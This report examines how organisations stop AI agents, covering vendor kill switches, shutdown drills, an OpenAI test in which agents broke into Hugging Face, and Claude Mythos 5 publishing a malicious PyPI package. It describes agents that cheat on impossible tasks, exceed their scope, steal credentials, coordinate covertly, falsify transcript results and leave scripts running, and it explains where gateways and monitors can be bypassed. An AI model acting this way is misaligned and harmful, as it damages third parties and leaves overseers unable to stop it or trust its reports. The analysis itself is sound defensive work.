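The June withdrawal also disrupted defensive use of the models. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and the order interrupted their search for flaws in their own systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). More than a hundred technology and security executives, some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to reverse the order. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that blunt restrictions could slow repairs and push teams towards less transparent workarounds.

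Axios reports that some companies replaced Fable 5 with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. The security expert Alex Stamos told *The Verge*, as quoted by thezvi, that the industry was signing backup contracts with non-US companies and setting up open-weight models. These are journalists' and executives' impressions, and none includes a count of the companies that switched or the agents that stopped.

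### Weights on other people's computers

Every request to Fable 5 goes to a computer that Anthropic or one of its partners controls, where the company can refuse it. A developer gives up this control when it publishes a model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model with ordinary software on their own machine, without sending requests that the developer could refuse.

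The developer can delete the download page and shut down any version it hosts, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. The developer could include software that checks for permission before the model runs, but a user who controls the machine can remove the check. The developer also could not repeat Anthropic's June repair, because nobody running an existing copy has to install a new classifier.

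In *The Wrong Lever*, the commentator adakonig argues that the order therefore pushed users towards open models, the one kind that no executive order can reach, and cites Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as a strong example. The order's reach was also limited because an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7, was among those that reproduced the exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests.

Large open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many firms rent access from a hosting company. The host can disable its own copy, but the customer can then use the same weights with another host. If the purchasing agent's fallback is an open-weight model on the firm's own computer, no outside company can cut off the model's output.

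## Switching off one agent inside a company: commercial kill switches

Withdrawing a model stops every agent that depends on it. A firm with one misbehaving agent usually wants to stop that agent and keep the rest working, and in 2026 several software companies announced kill switches for single agents. Some act in the platform where the agent runs, some at a gateway that its traffic passes through, and some on the computer itself. Vendors often describe a more limited shutdown in their documentation than in their advertising.

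### ServiceNow's manual procedure

Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle support tickets, purchase requests and other internal work, and they can build agents that act on those records. ServiceNow demonstrated a kill switch for agents at its conference in May 2026. In a later post on its community forum, ServiceNow said the switch was still a month or two away. Some customers had said they could not wait, so the post explains how to stop an agent by hand.

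Suppose the purchasing agent runs on this platform, with a trigger that starts it whenever someone updates an approved purchase request, and it has begun to order the same paper repeatedly. The core of the procedure has five steps:

1. Cancel the run from the panel beside the purchase request. This needs no administrator, so the clerk who notices the problem can do it. It ends one run.
2. If the agent is stuck, an administrator opens the list of active transactions and terminates the agent's job. This ends the work the server is doing for the agent at that moment.
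3. Cancel any execution plans that remain "In Progress". An execution plan is the platform's record of a run, and the administrator finds the stuck ones by sorting a table.
4. Deactivate the trigger, so that it cannot start further runs.
5. Switch the agent's status to "Off", which prevents any new run from starting.

Cancelling runs halts execution, while switching off the trigger and the agent disables services. None of the steps revokes a credential.

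If the administrator stops after step 3, the agent will probably start again. Cancelling a run doesn't change the purchase request, which still meets the trigger's condition, so a new run begins when a colleague comments on it. The agent can also restart itself if it adds a note to the request each time it places an order, because the note counts as an update and each run then triggers the next.

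If the trigger starts runs quickly, it is better to deactivate it (step 4) first. Suppose 30 runs are in progress, the trigger starts two more every minute, and the administrator can cancel three a minute. If she leaves the trigger on, the backlog shrinks by only one run a minute, and clearing it takes 30 minutes and 90 cancellations. Deactivating the trigger first reduces this to 10 minutes and 30 cancellations.

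Some platforms disable an agent and its triggers in one step. According to Notion's *Disable or re-enable an agent in a space*, switching off an agent in the company's workplace software also stops its triggers from firing, so nobody has to remember to disable them separately in an emergency. Switching the agent back on restores normal operation, so someone has to repair any faulty trigger first.

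### An automatic switch that takes three days

ServiceNow also uses the name "kill switch" for a feature that detects only runaway triggers. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) gives the default settings. A trigger counts as runaway when it fires five times in 24 hours on each of 25 records. A scheduled job checks for this once a day. By default, the feature only sends warning emails. If a customer turns on "enforce" mode, it deactivates the trigger on the third consecutive day.

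The trigger must therefore have started at least 5 × 25 × 3 = 375 runs before the feature acts. A trigger that fires 1,000 times a day on each of 24 records starts 24,000 runs a day but never qualifies. Customers can lower the thresholds, but the check still runs only once a day.

These settings make more sense given the feature's main purpose, which is to save customers from paying for needless runs. The platform tries to log each run before it begins, but the run goes ahead even if logging fails, so a fault in the log could hide a runaway trigger. That is reasonable for a billing safeguard but makes the feature a poor emergency stop.

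The broader switch from the May demonstration is part of AI Control Tower, ServiceNow's product for keeping track of a company's AI systems. The Letter Two (2026) reported that ServiceNow planned to make the upgraded product generally available in August. ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* (2025), since extended to cover later patches, list the switch under Patch 11. It can deactivate and reinstate ServiceNow's own agents and those on two Amazon platforms, with limited support for Google's Vertex AI. The notes do not list support for agents on employees' laptops. The switch can also revoke an agent's session tokens through Okta, but a service that checks tokens locally will accept them until they expire.

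### MuleSoft blocks an identity

MuleSoft, which belongs to Salesforce, sells a gateway that sits between a firm's agents and the models, tools and other agents they use. Its Agent Kill Switch is a rule that the gateway applies to this traffic. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains how it works. The harness sends its request for model output to a model proxy in the gateway, along with a signed token that identifies the agent. The proxy checks the signature, reads the agent's identifier and refuses the request if an operator has quarantined that agent, much as OpenAI's engines refuse a job that Control Room has stopped.

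This takes a lot of preparation. The feature works only on gateways that the customer runs itself. Administrators must register each agent under a unique ID, set up the firm's identity provider to include that ID in the agent's tokens, and add the rule to every proxy separately. They can also type in the identifiers to block, but these must match exactly. Blocking "purchasing-agent-1" does not block "purchasing-agent-2", so administrators can stop one faulty copy without affecting the other, but if both are faulty they must block both.

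MuleSoft promises more than this in its announcements. In the post announcing the product's general availability, it claims that a quarantine blocks an agent at every model proxy simultaneously and that neighbouring agents will also refuse its requests. According to the documentation, however, the block covers only proxies that have the rule, so if a firm has added it to eleven of its twelve proxies, the agent can still get through the twelfth.

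MuleSoft made a stronger claim in an earlier announcement, before the product was on sale. It wrote that killing an agent instantly revokes its tokens and blocks the credentials it relies on, so the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* repeated the claim and attributed it to the company. But the documented procedure covers only access to the proxies, and the button that reverses it is labeled "Restore Model Access". The claim may still be true, and a customer can easily check it by quarantining a test agent and then trying the agent's credential at the supplier's ordering service.

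The announcements also list four scopes for a stop: one request, one session, one agent, or a whole tenant (everything under the customer's account). The documentation gives steps only for stopping one agent. The earlier announcement describes both a "soft stop", which lets current work finish, and a "hard stop", which cuts traffic at once. The later one presents only the hard stop as a feature, but advises customers to define both for each critical agent.

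A stop of this kind is easy to reverse, because the gateway can restore the agent's access to a model. MuleSoft claims that restoring an agent returns it to exactly the state it was in before, so a mistaken stop wastes only seconds. But the gateway cannot bring back a supplier's offer that expired during the pause, and the harness may have crashed after a series of refused requests.

A companion rule flags suspicious behaviour but never quarantines an agent without human review. After an alert, it waits an hour by default before sending another about the same agent and the same kind of problem. If an operator misses the first alert, an agent taking 20 actions a minute could take another 1,200 before the next alert. Administrators can shorten the wait to a minute, but people may then get so many repeat alerts that they ignore them.

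### What CrowdStrike had ready

CrowdStrike is a security company whose customers install its monitoring program, the Falcon sensor, on their computers. On 3 November 2026 it announced an AI Kill Switch, available immediately to customers of its agent-monitoring product Falcon Guardian, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. CrowdStrike said in its press release that defenders could terminate an agent where it runs, keep it from relaunching on one or more chosen computers, and cut off its access to the company network. An authorised administrator has to trigger the switch, and the system logs each use.

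According to the same release, the switch would stop agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". An endpoint is a computer such as a laptop or server. A gateway can refuse an agent's traffic but cannot end a process on a laptop, so terminating an agent where it runs was still only planned at launch. The release does not describe the relaunch block or the network cut-off as planned, and it gives no time limit or test result for either.

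The gateway stop was less selective than a switch for one agent. On the product page, CrowdStrike offers to cut off access to designated models and providers, with stops by type of agent "coming soon". To stop the purchasing agent this way, the firm would have to cut off the agent's model for everything else that uses it through the gateway. This would be a smaller version of the June withdrawal of Fable 5. Even a stop by type might halt every copy of a coding assistant when only one is misbehaving.

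CrowdStrike had put the product together quickly. When it introduced Falcon Guardian on 1 September, it said the product would include the gateway later. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) reported that the software could already shut down agents that a firm's security team had not approved. That does not help with an approved agent that goes wrong. Before the November launch, a CrowdStrike executive told SiliconANGLE that the company had no kill switch for a rogue agent, at least not in the form customers might expect.

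| | ServiceNow's manual steps | MuleSoft | CrowdStrike at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the stop acts | The platform that runs the agent | Model proxies in the gateway | The gateway, with the endpoint to follow; network cut-off also announced |
| What one stop covers | A run, a trigger or an agent | One agent in the documentation; also a request, session or tenant in the announcements | A model or provider, with agent type to follow |
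| Who can order it | Any user for a single run, administrators for the rest | An operator with the right permissions | An authorised administrator |
| Main claim to test | That no run restarts | That the stop also revokes tokens | That it ends the agent's process |

Other vendors sell similar switches. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions one from Trust3 AI that can stop an agent automatically when the agent's security score falls below a set level. This avoids the delay of waiting for a person to act, but the switch then depends on the score being accurate.

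### What a gateway misses

A gateway stops only the traffic that passes through it. If the purchasing agent's harness has its own key to a model provider, it can call the provider directly. The harness can also avoid the gateway by using an open-weight model on the same computer. If the supplier's ordering service accepts orders straight from the harness, a gateway that handles only model traffic will not block them. An employee may also build an agent and never connect it to the gateway.

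MuleSoft notes that most enterprises run several gateways from different vendors, and that staff end up writing the same rule separately for each. An agent stopped at one gateway may still get through another.

A firm can close some of these routes by keeping the keys away from its agents. MuleSoft offers to store providers' keys in a vault and fetch them only when needed, so developers put a reference in their code instead of the key. An agent that bypasses the gateway then has no key to give the provider. The firm can also set its firewall to block direct connections to model companies. Neither measure affects a model running locally or a script that the agent started before the stop.

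Endpoint software can end an agent's processes whether or not they use the network, but it works only on computers where the firm has installed it. If a firm's purchasing agent runs on ServiceNow's servers, CrowdStrike's sensor on a laptop at the firm cannot end it, and the firm must use ServiceNow's own switch. A firm that runs agents in several places needs a way to stop them in each place and a list of where each agent runs.

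### Knowing which agent to stop

Ariel Parnes, chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, thinks vendors are working on the easier half of the problem. He told Cybernews that a kill switch is a brake, and "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it" (*CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*). In his view, the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, knowing in time, and proving afterwards what the agent did.

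Good evidence supports him. MuleSoft cites a survey of 306 chief information security officers in which fewer than half could identify every agent in their organisation. The figure needs some caution because MuleSoft sells a remedy for this problem and does not name the survey. Detection is difficult even for the companies that build the models. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight of them in all ten.

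A prepared stop still saves time after staff have identified the agent. Suppose they take 10 minutes to notice duplicate orders and 15 to trace them to the purchasing agent. They might then need another 20 minutes to find the right console and a colleague with permission to use it, but only one minute if they have a rehearsed switch. The switch cuts the total from 45 minutes to 26, so an agent taking 20 actions a minute takes 520 actions instead of 900. Parnes is right about the remaining time, since staff spend 25 of the 26 minutes noticing the fault and finding its source.

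A switch that can pause one agent at a time also helps staff find out which agent is at fault. Suppose sixteen agents can order paper, and nobody knows which one is sending duplicate orders. Staff pause eight of them. If the duplicates continue, the faulty agent is among the other eight, so staff restore the first group and pause half of the second. Four rounds are enough to find it. The method assumes that only one agent is at fault and that it sends duplicates often enough for staff to tell when they have stopped. If the orders were for something dangerous, staff should pause all sixteen at once and find the faulty agent by restoring them gradually.

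MuleSoft logs who stopped an agent, when, and how much the stop affected. That log helps explain the firm's response, but to prove what the agent did, investigators also need records of the agent's requests and the supplier's list of orders. They should copy any records on the agent's machine before anyone restarts it.

### The stand-down drill

The dependable way to find out whether one of these products works is to test it when nothing is wrong. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and stopped all activity. Both checks are necessary because an agent may keep its credentials after it is halted, or keep running after it loses them.

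The drill should test the agents while they work as a team. In OpenAI's July tests, agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, which tests of single agents could have missed. Ordinary software can also undo a stop, even if no model is trying to evade it. A supervising program may treat a stopped agent as crashed and start a replacement, or another agent may pick up a task that the stopped one left in its queue. Testing ten agents individually takes only ten tests, but there are 90 ways (10 × 9) for one of them to hand work to another.

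The firm could run the drill with its purchasing, price-comparison and translation agents, using a test account at the supplier. Before the order to stop, staff make sure that a background script is running, a scheduled search is due soon and a message from one agent is waiting for another to read it. The person on call gives the order through the usual console. The engineer who built the system should only watch, since she may be on holiday during a real emergency.

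Staff then look for four things that may have survived:

- **Processes.** They list what is running on every machine the agents used, including scripts and sub-agents.
- **Sessions.** They look for open connections at the model gateway and at each outside service.
- **Queued jobs.** They inspect schedules and message queues, then send an email that would normally start the purchasing agent.
- **Access.** They try each of the agents' credentials from a separate program. They also try to reach the model provider without going through the gateway.

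They have to keep watching for at least as long as the longest interval between scheduled runs. If one agent has a job that runs every night, a check that ends after an hour will not catch it.

The table gives invented results for such a drill.

| Where staff look | What they find | Time after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway log | Last model request accepted | 4 seconds |
| Supplier's test account | Last order placed | 31 seconds |
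| Scheduler | A new run begins from the test email | 15 minutes |
| Process list | A price-checking script is still running | 20 minutes |

The gateway's console would report a successful stop in four seconds. The supplier's record shows 31 seconds, probably because the harness already had an order to place. But the new run and the surviving script mean the team has not stopped, so the drill has no stop latency to report. Staff should write "failed" in the record and note which trigger and which script caused the failure.

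### What to write down

A useful record lets someone else repeat the drill and compare the results. It should contain:

- who gave the order, through which console, and when the fault was first visible, the decision made and the order sent;
- the agents, machines, triggers and credentials that staff expected to stop, and any they discovered during the drill;
- the time of the last successful action at each service, taken from that service's log;
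- every process, session, queued job and working credential that remained, and every restart with its cause;
- orders that finished after the stop, orders left half-done, and what staff did about them;
- how long the restoration took, and whether the agents repeated or lost any work;
- the versions and settings of the software, the repairs that staff made, and the date of the next drill.

The clocks on these systems have to agree, because a one-minute difference between two logs would make it impossible to measure a latency of a few seconds. The interval between tests also limits precision. If staff try a credential every ten seconds, they know when it stopped working only to within ten seconds.

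MuleSoft advises customers to practice stopping and restoring an agent outside production before they need to do it for real. It is right to start there, because a failed restoration harms nobody. But a test system may have fewer triggers and different keys, so customers eventually have to run the drill on their real agents, at a quiet hour and with harmless tasks.

One successful drill proves little about a stop that fails at random. A stop with a 14% chance of failure would still pass twenty independent drills about 5% of the time. But many failures are not random. A forgotten trigger will restart the agent in every drill that tests it, so the firm will usually learn more by varying the drills than by repeating the same one. For example, staff might give the stop order while one gateway is down, or just after an agent has started a sub-agent.

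Homeland Security Newswire recommends that organisations withhold system access from agents until they are sure they can stop them. A firm already running agents can apply the same rule before granting one a new permission. For instance, before letting the purchasing agent pay invoices, staff would add the payment account to the drill and confirm that the stop also cuts off the agent's access to that account.

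## Stopping another company's agents: the Hugging Face intrusion

A firm can rehearse stopping its own agents because it controls their consoles, keys and schedules, but it controls none of these when someone else's agents get into its systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and for nine days neither company could stop them completely. Hugging Face could shut the agents out but did not know they belonged to OpenAI, which could halt them but was unaware of what they had done.

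### Nine days in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted, and they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet through it. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and the agents turned to cheating. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. The agents used the credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter its production systems, collect more credentials and copy four private code repositories.

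| Date (UTC) | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents extract the first data at 04:38 | Tests continue |
| 12 July | Agents spread through several clusters | Many agents stop at about 01:30, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | The company cuts off the agents' access | |
| 16 July | The company discloses the intrusion | |
| 17 July | | Staff ask Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data is affected |
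| 19 July | | An alert arrives at 12:03, and staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The company confirms matching evidence | Staff find Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files |

On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

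### What each company could cut off

A target can refuse an attacker's requests without knowing who is attacking. It can therefore act before the agents' operator does, but it can stop the agents only on its own systems. The table sorts the steps listed in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report.

| Method | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Execution halt | Removed the intruder's foothold and rebuilt the affected machines | Stopped the ExploitGym runs, then all training and inference with the main model involved and its derivatives |
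| Credential revocation | Revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution | Revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July after an earlier incident, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created on 20 July |
| Service disablement | Closed the data-processing routes the agents had used to get in | Blocked new ExploitGym runs, cut network access and removed Artifactory from the test environment |

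OpenAI's wider pause of tool-using frontier research runs came on top of these steps.

Hugging Face cut off the intrusion about two days after data first left its systems. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day. Its investigators used language models to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried hosted models, which blocked the work because the logs contained real attack code, so they ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. A company that expects to use a model in an emergency should check beforehand that it will process logs containing attack code.

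Hugging Face also asked Modal, a cloud company, to lock the agents out of a customer's sandbox that they had taken over as a base, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The report also describes how some agents responded when their keys stopped working. One considered making a new token and then decided to wait. Another took the error for an overloaded service and planned to wait until it recovered. A third told the other agents that the credential no longer worked. None of the three took the refusal as an order to stop, so each could still try another route or another company.

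OpenAI could stop the agents themselves, but it was slow to do so. On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a store in OpenAI's cloud and took full control of one of its machines. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that every job using the model's family was shut down. But on 29 July staff found another version still running, with little traffic, so stopping every copy took almost ten days.

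Even if OpenAI had halted the agents instantly, Hugging Face would still have had to remove a program the agents had installed on its machines. The program checked for new instructions every five seconds and would have kept running after the agents stopped.

### Twelve hundred agents

Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board in Artifactory to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The figures are approximate because the researchers had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material.

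Stopping the agents one at a time would have been far too slow. If an administrator needed two minutes to find and stop each one, stopping 700 would have taken 23 hours and 20 minutes. The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters. Agents also joined the attack quickly, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began.

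The attack slowed but did not end after it lost its leading agents by accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously. All eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but doesn't know what it was. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, although the attack's failure to produce anything useful for cheating may also have contributed. The remaining agents still got into Hugging Face's private network at 22:59 that evening and copied source code less than two hours later.

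The surviving agents could continue because the work did not depend on any one agent. The agent that started the board had given its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. Some agents left scripts that would report to the board after their runs ended. After 13 July, a later group found the board and adopted its method of signing messages. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used it to create new administrator credentials, so deleting the old ones would not have kept them out.

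OpenAI had already tried to clean up once, on 5 July, when it took Artifactory offline after agents overloaded it. The replacement started the next day with none of the old messages. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon. The main model had been trained during the period when agents could use Artifactory this way, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded improvised communication. Erasing the board did not change the model's weights, so every new copy started with the same habit.

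An operator therefore has to choose which group to stop, and every choice here had a gap:

- **One model.** METR attributes about 95% of the attacking agents to an internal research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells. Halting only the internal model would have left about 35 of the 700.
- **One test.** Stopping ExploitGym covers both models, but leaves the messages and keys for agents in other runs to find.
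- **One channel.** Disabling Artifactory removes the main board and a route to the internet. Agents had also exchanged files through outside services, though much less often.

OpenAI eventually did all three. The order matters for the same reason as with ServiceNow's triggers. If staff block new runs and close the channel first, fewer agents can join or collect the notes while staff stop those still running.

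*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers safety in large groups of interacting agents. Its requirements for interruption include tracking sub-processes and resuming safely. Tracking sub-processes would have caught the scripts that agents left behind, but it would have missed most of the collaboration because these agents had not launched one another. They were separate runs that happened to share a package store, so an operator also needs a record of which agents can read and write the same storage. The restart on 7 July shows how resuming can go wrong. Staff had fixed the flaw they knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the importance of the message board.

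### Would an earlier alert have stopped the attack?

OpenAI has since extended a system that monitors its models' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons towards an action. The company claims that this system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July.

The timing is believable. An alert a full day ahead would have had to arrive by 04:38 on 10 July. By then, agents had been reaching the internet for more than two days and had taken over the sandbox at Modal. The agents also did not hide their reasoning. One that joined the attack wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

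No one outside OpenAI has tested the claim yet. The company's report does not identify the activity that would have set off the alarm or give a rate of false alarms. That rate could be high, because ExploitGym's tasks involve breaking into software, and the monitor has to distinguish permitted attacks from other activity across tens of thousands of runs. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and planned repairs, so its investigation provides no evidence for or against the claim.

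The two reports also seem to disagree about the logs. OpenAI writes that it observed no attempt to falsify the record of an agent's commands that affected the logs its monitors read. METR found falsified commands or results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts OpenAI supplied. Both can be true if the monitors read a different log. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, which the monitors mainly read.

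The greater doubt is whether staff would have acted on a page. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them, and the technical report gives the dates. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security tool raised an alert. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory to pass messages and move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The alert of 5 July led to a two-day interruption. Given this record, staff paged on 9 July might well have decided again to carry on.

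OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule, which makes a pause the default, addresses this weakness more directly than better detection does. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when the people it pages do not respond. That might still not have stopped the run after the alert of 27 June, because staff did respond and judged the run acceptable. They had no rule that agents using an unapproved channel must be stopped even if their activity looks like part of the test.

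### Identifiers and a contact route

Hugging Face had no quick way to find the one company that could halt the intruding agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems to fill such gaps, including identifiers that link an agent's actions to the agent and those responsible for it, and channels for reporting incidents.

Each of the purchasing agent's orders, for example, might carry an identifier signed by the firm. When the supplier sees forty identical orders, it would block them, look up the identifier and send the firm's on-call contact the times and order numbers. The firm would then halt that agent, check for copies and tell the supplier when it has finished. The supplier's block would limit the damage in the meantime.

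Reporting the intrusion on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off access, would have been too late to prevent the theft there, but it could have led OpenAI to halt its agents six days sooner, before they took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to METR, Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots on 10 July because their requests came from an OpenAI server. An automatic notice to the server's owner might have alerted OpenAI the day before the breach, if someone had read it.

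A telephone number alone would not have been enough, because the companies were already in touch. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, but nobody linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents. Three days later, a few details were enough to make the link. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files, and its investigation had found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. It is not public when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname. If it had the name by 17 July, a standard exchange of hostnames, accounts and affected credentials could have revealed the link in that first conversation. The companies could have checked for matching credentials without revealing them by comparing hashes, short codes that identify long random keys without disclosing them.

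Identifiers have a serious weakness in a case like this one. These agents used other people's credentials and sent requests through outside services, and at least one looked for connections that would pass for a home user's. An agent that does this will not identify itself. The operator would have to attach the identifier at a network gateway that the agent cannot alter, but OpenAI believed that these runs had no direct route to the internet. The identifier would have helped only if OpenAI had attached it to all traffic leaving its network, including traffic from the package store.

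The target may also have no operator to call. On 16 July Hugging Face thought its attacker might be using an open-weight model, which need not carry an identifier or a contact. Identifiers would still help a target decide which agents to trust, because if most legitimate agents carried one, a service could give unidentified agents fewer permissions and a lower rate limit.

The contact route also needs protection from false reports. If an operator halted agents whenever a stranger complained, a competitor could shut down a firm's purchasing, much as the impostor did with Ash. The operator should verify who is reporting and ask for evidence it can match to its own logs. While it checks, it can pause the agents named in the report.

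## Stopping in the middle of an external action: Knight Capital and a published software package

An operator who halts the right agent still has to deal with what it has already done in other people's systems. One of the best-documented cases of how much this can cost did not involve AI. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the US stockbroker Knight Capital made unintended trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

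### Four million trades from 212 orders

The program, a router called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges and other venues until the whole order was complete. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, traced the fault, and Knight settled without admitting or denying its findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), SMARS still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

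In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, set on certain orders, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. For an order of 1,000 shares bought 100 at a time, the server should have stopped after ten purchases, but without the counter it kept buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS.

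The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The loss averaged about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes, although Knight did not lose the money at a steady rate as the trades went through. When the router stopped, the firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. The loss came from these positions, which remained after the router stopped.

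The trades also affected other investors, some of whom got worse prices than they otherwise would have, while others got better ones. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

### The fix that spread the fault

Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Reverting to the previous version is a common remedy for a bad software release, but incoming orders still carried the flag and the seven servers still had Power Peg on them, so those servers began to malfunction like the eighth. If the servers shared the flagged orders equally, the proportion of new flagged orders handled incorrectly rose from one in eight to all of them.

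Staff who don't know the cause of a fault can predict the effect of disconnecting a router from the market, but not the effect of reverting to an older version of the software. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in an incident like this one, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Refusing new customer orders would not have been enough either, because the router would have kept working on any it had already accepted. The router made 4 million trades while processing only 212 orders. Switching off the purchasing agent's mail trigger would likewise leave the agent working on any request it had already started.

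### Warnings and limits that could not stop the router

Knight had several safeguards that might have helped, but nothing connected them to the router.

| What Knight had | Why it didn't stop the trading |
|---|---|
| 97 automatic emails about a "Power Peg disabled" error, the first of them 89 minutes before the market opened | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them |
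| A screen showing the firm's positions | It could not block orders, sent no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
| A $2 million limit on the account where unmatched trades collected | Exceeding it had no automatic effect |
| A cap on the price of each order | It did not apply to these 212 orders |

The $2 million limit could have made the biggest difference. Knight's unwanted positions eventually totalled about $6.65 billion. If they all passed through that account and grew at a steady rate, they increased by about $2.5 million a second and exceeded the limit in less than one second. Even at a hundredth of that rate, they would have reached the limit in about 80 seconds. An automatic link between the limit and the router would have prevented nearly all of the loss. The link might also have interrupted healthy trading on other days, because the account held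 positions from several sources. This mix also made it hard for staff to see where the new positions were coming from.

The SEC also found that Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, although the firm already had an automatic stop for some of one trading group's strategies. The previous October, another Knight system had used test data to quote prices in the real market, costing the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system but did not consider whether similar errors could occur in its other systems. It later paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the SEC's rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

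A firm can give its purchasing agent both kinds of control. A gateway could refuse any order that doesn't match an approved request and block further orders once the day's spending passes a limit. Either control would stop a run of identical orders before anyone knew why the agent was placing them.

### A package that outlived its publisher's control

Knight had to stop only its own router, but when an agent publishes something, other people's computers may start using it at once. Claude Mythos 5 published a software package during a security test that Anthropic ran with an outside company, Irregular. The model's task was to break into a fictional firm's systems. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

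Inside the test environment, the model found a document telling the fictional firm's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry where most Python programmers get their software, so that the target would install it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the package ran on 15 real systems.

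Nobody at either company ordered a stop. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, in under an hour according to a corrected account Anthropic gave in September. The model continued until its session timed out. Anthropic found out only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. It began the search and stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and by the next day it had identified the package and two other incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. The two it could reach had not noticed anything.

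Anthropic numbered the model's actions, so it is possible to work out what a halt at different points would have achieved.

| Halt after action | What the model had done | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | Decided to publish the package | No package |
| 560 | Looked for an email account and a phone number with which to register | Possibly some unused accounts |
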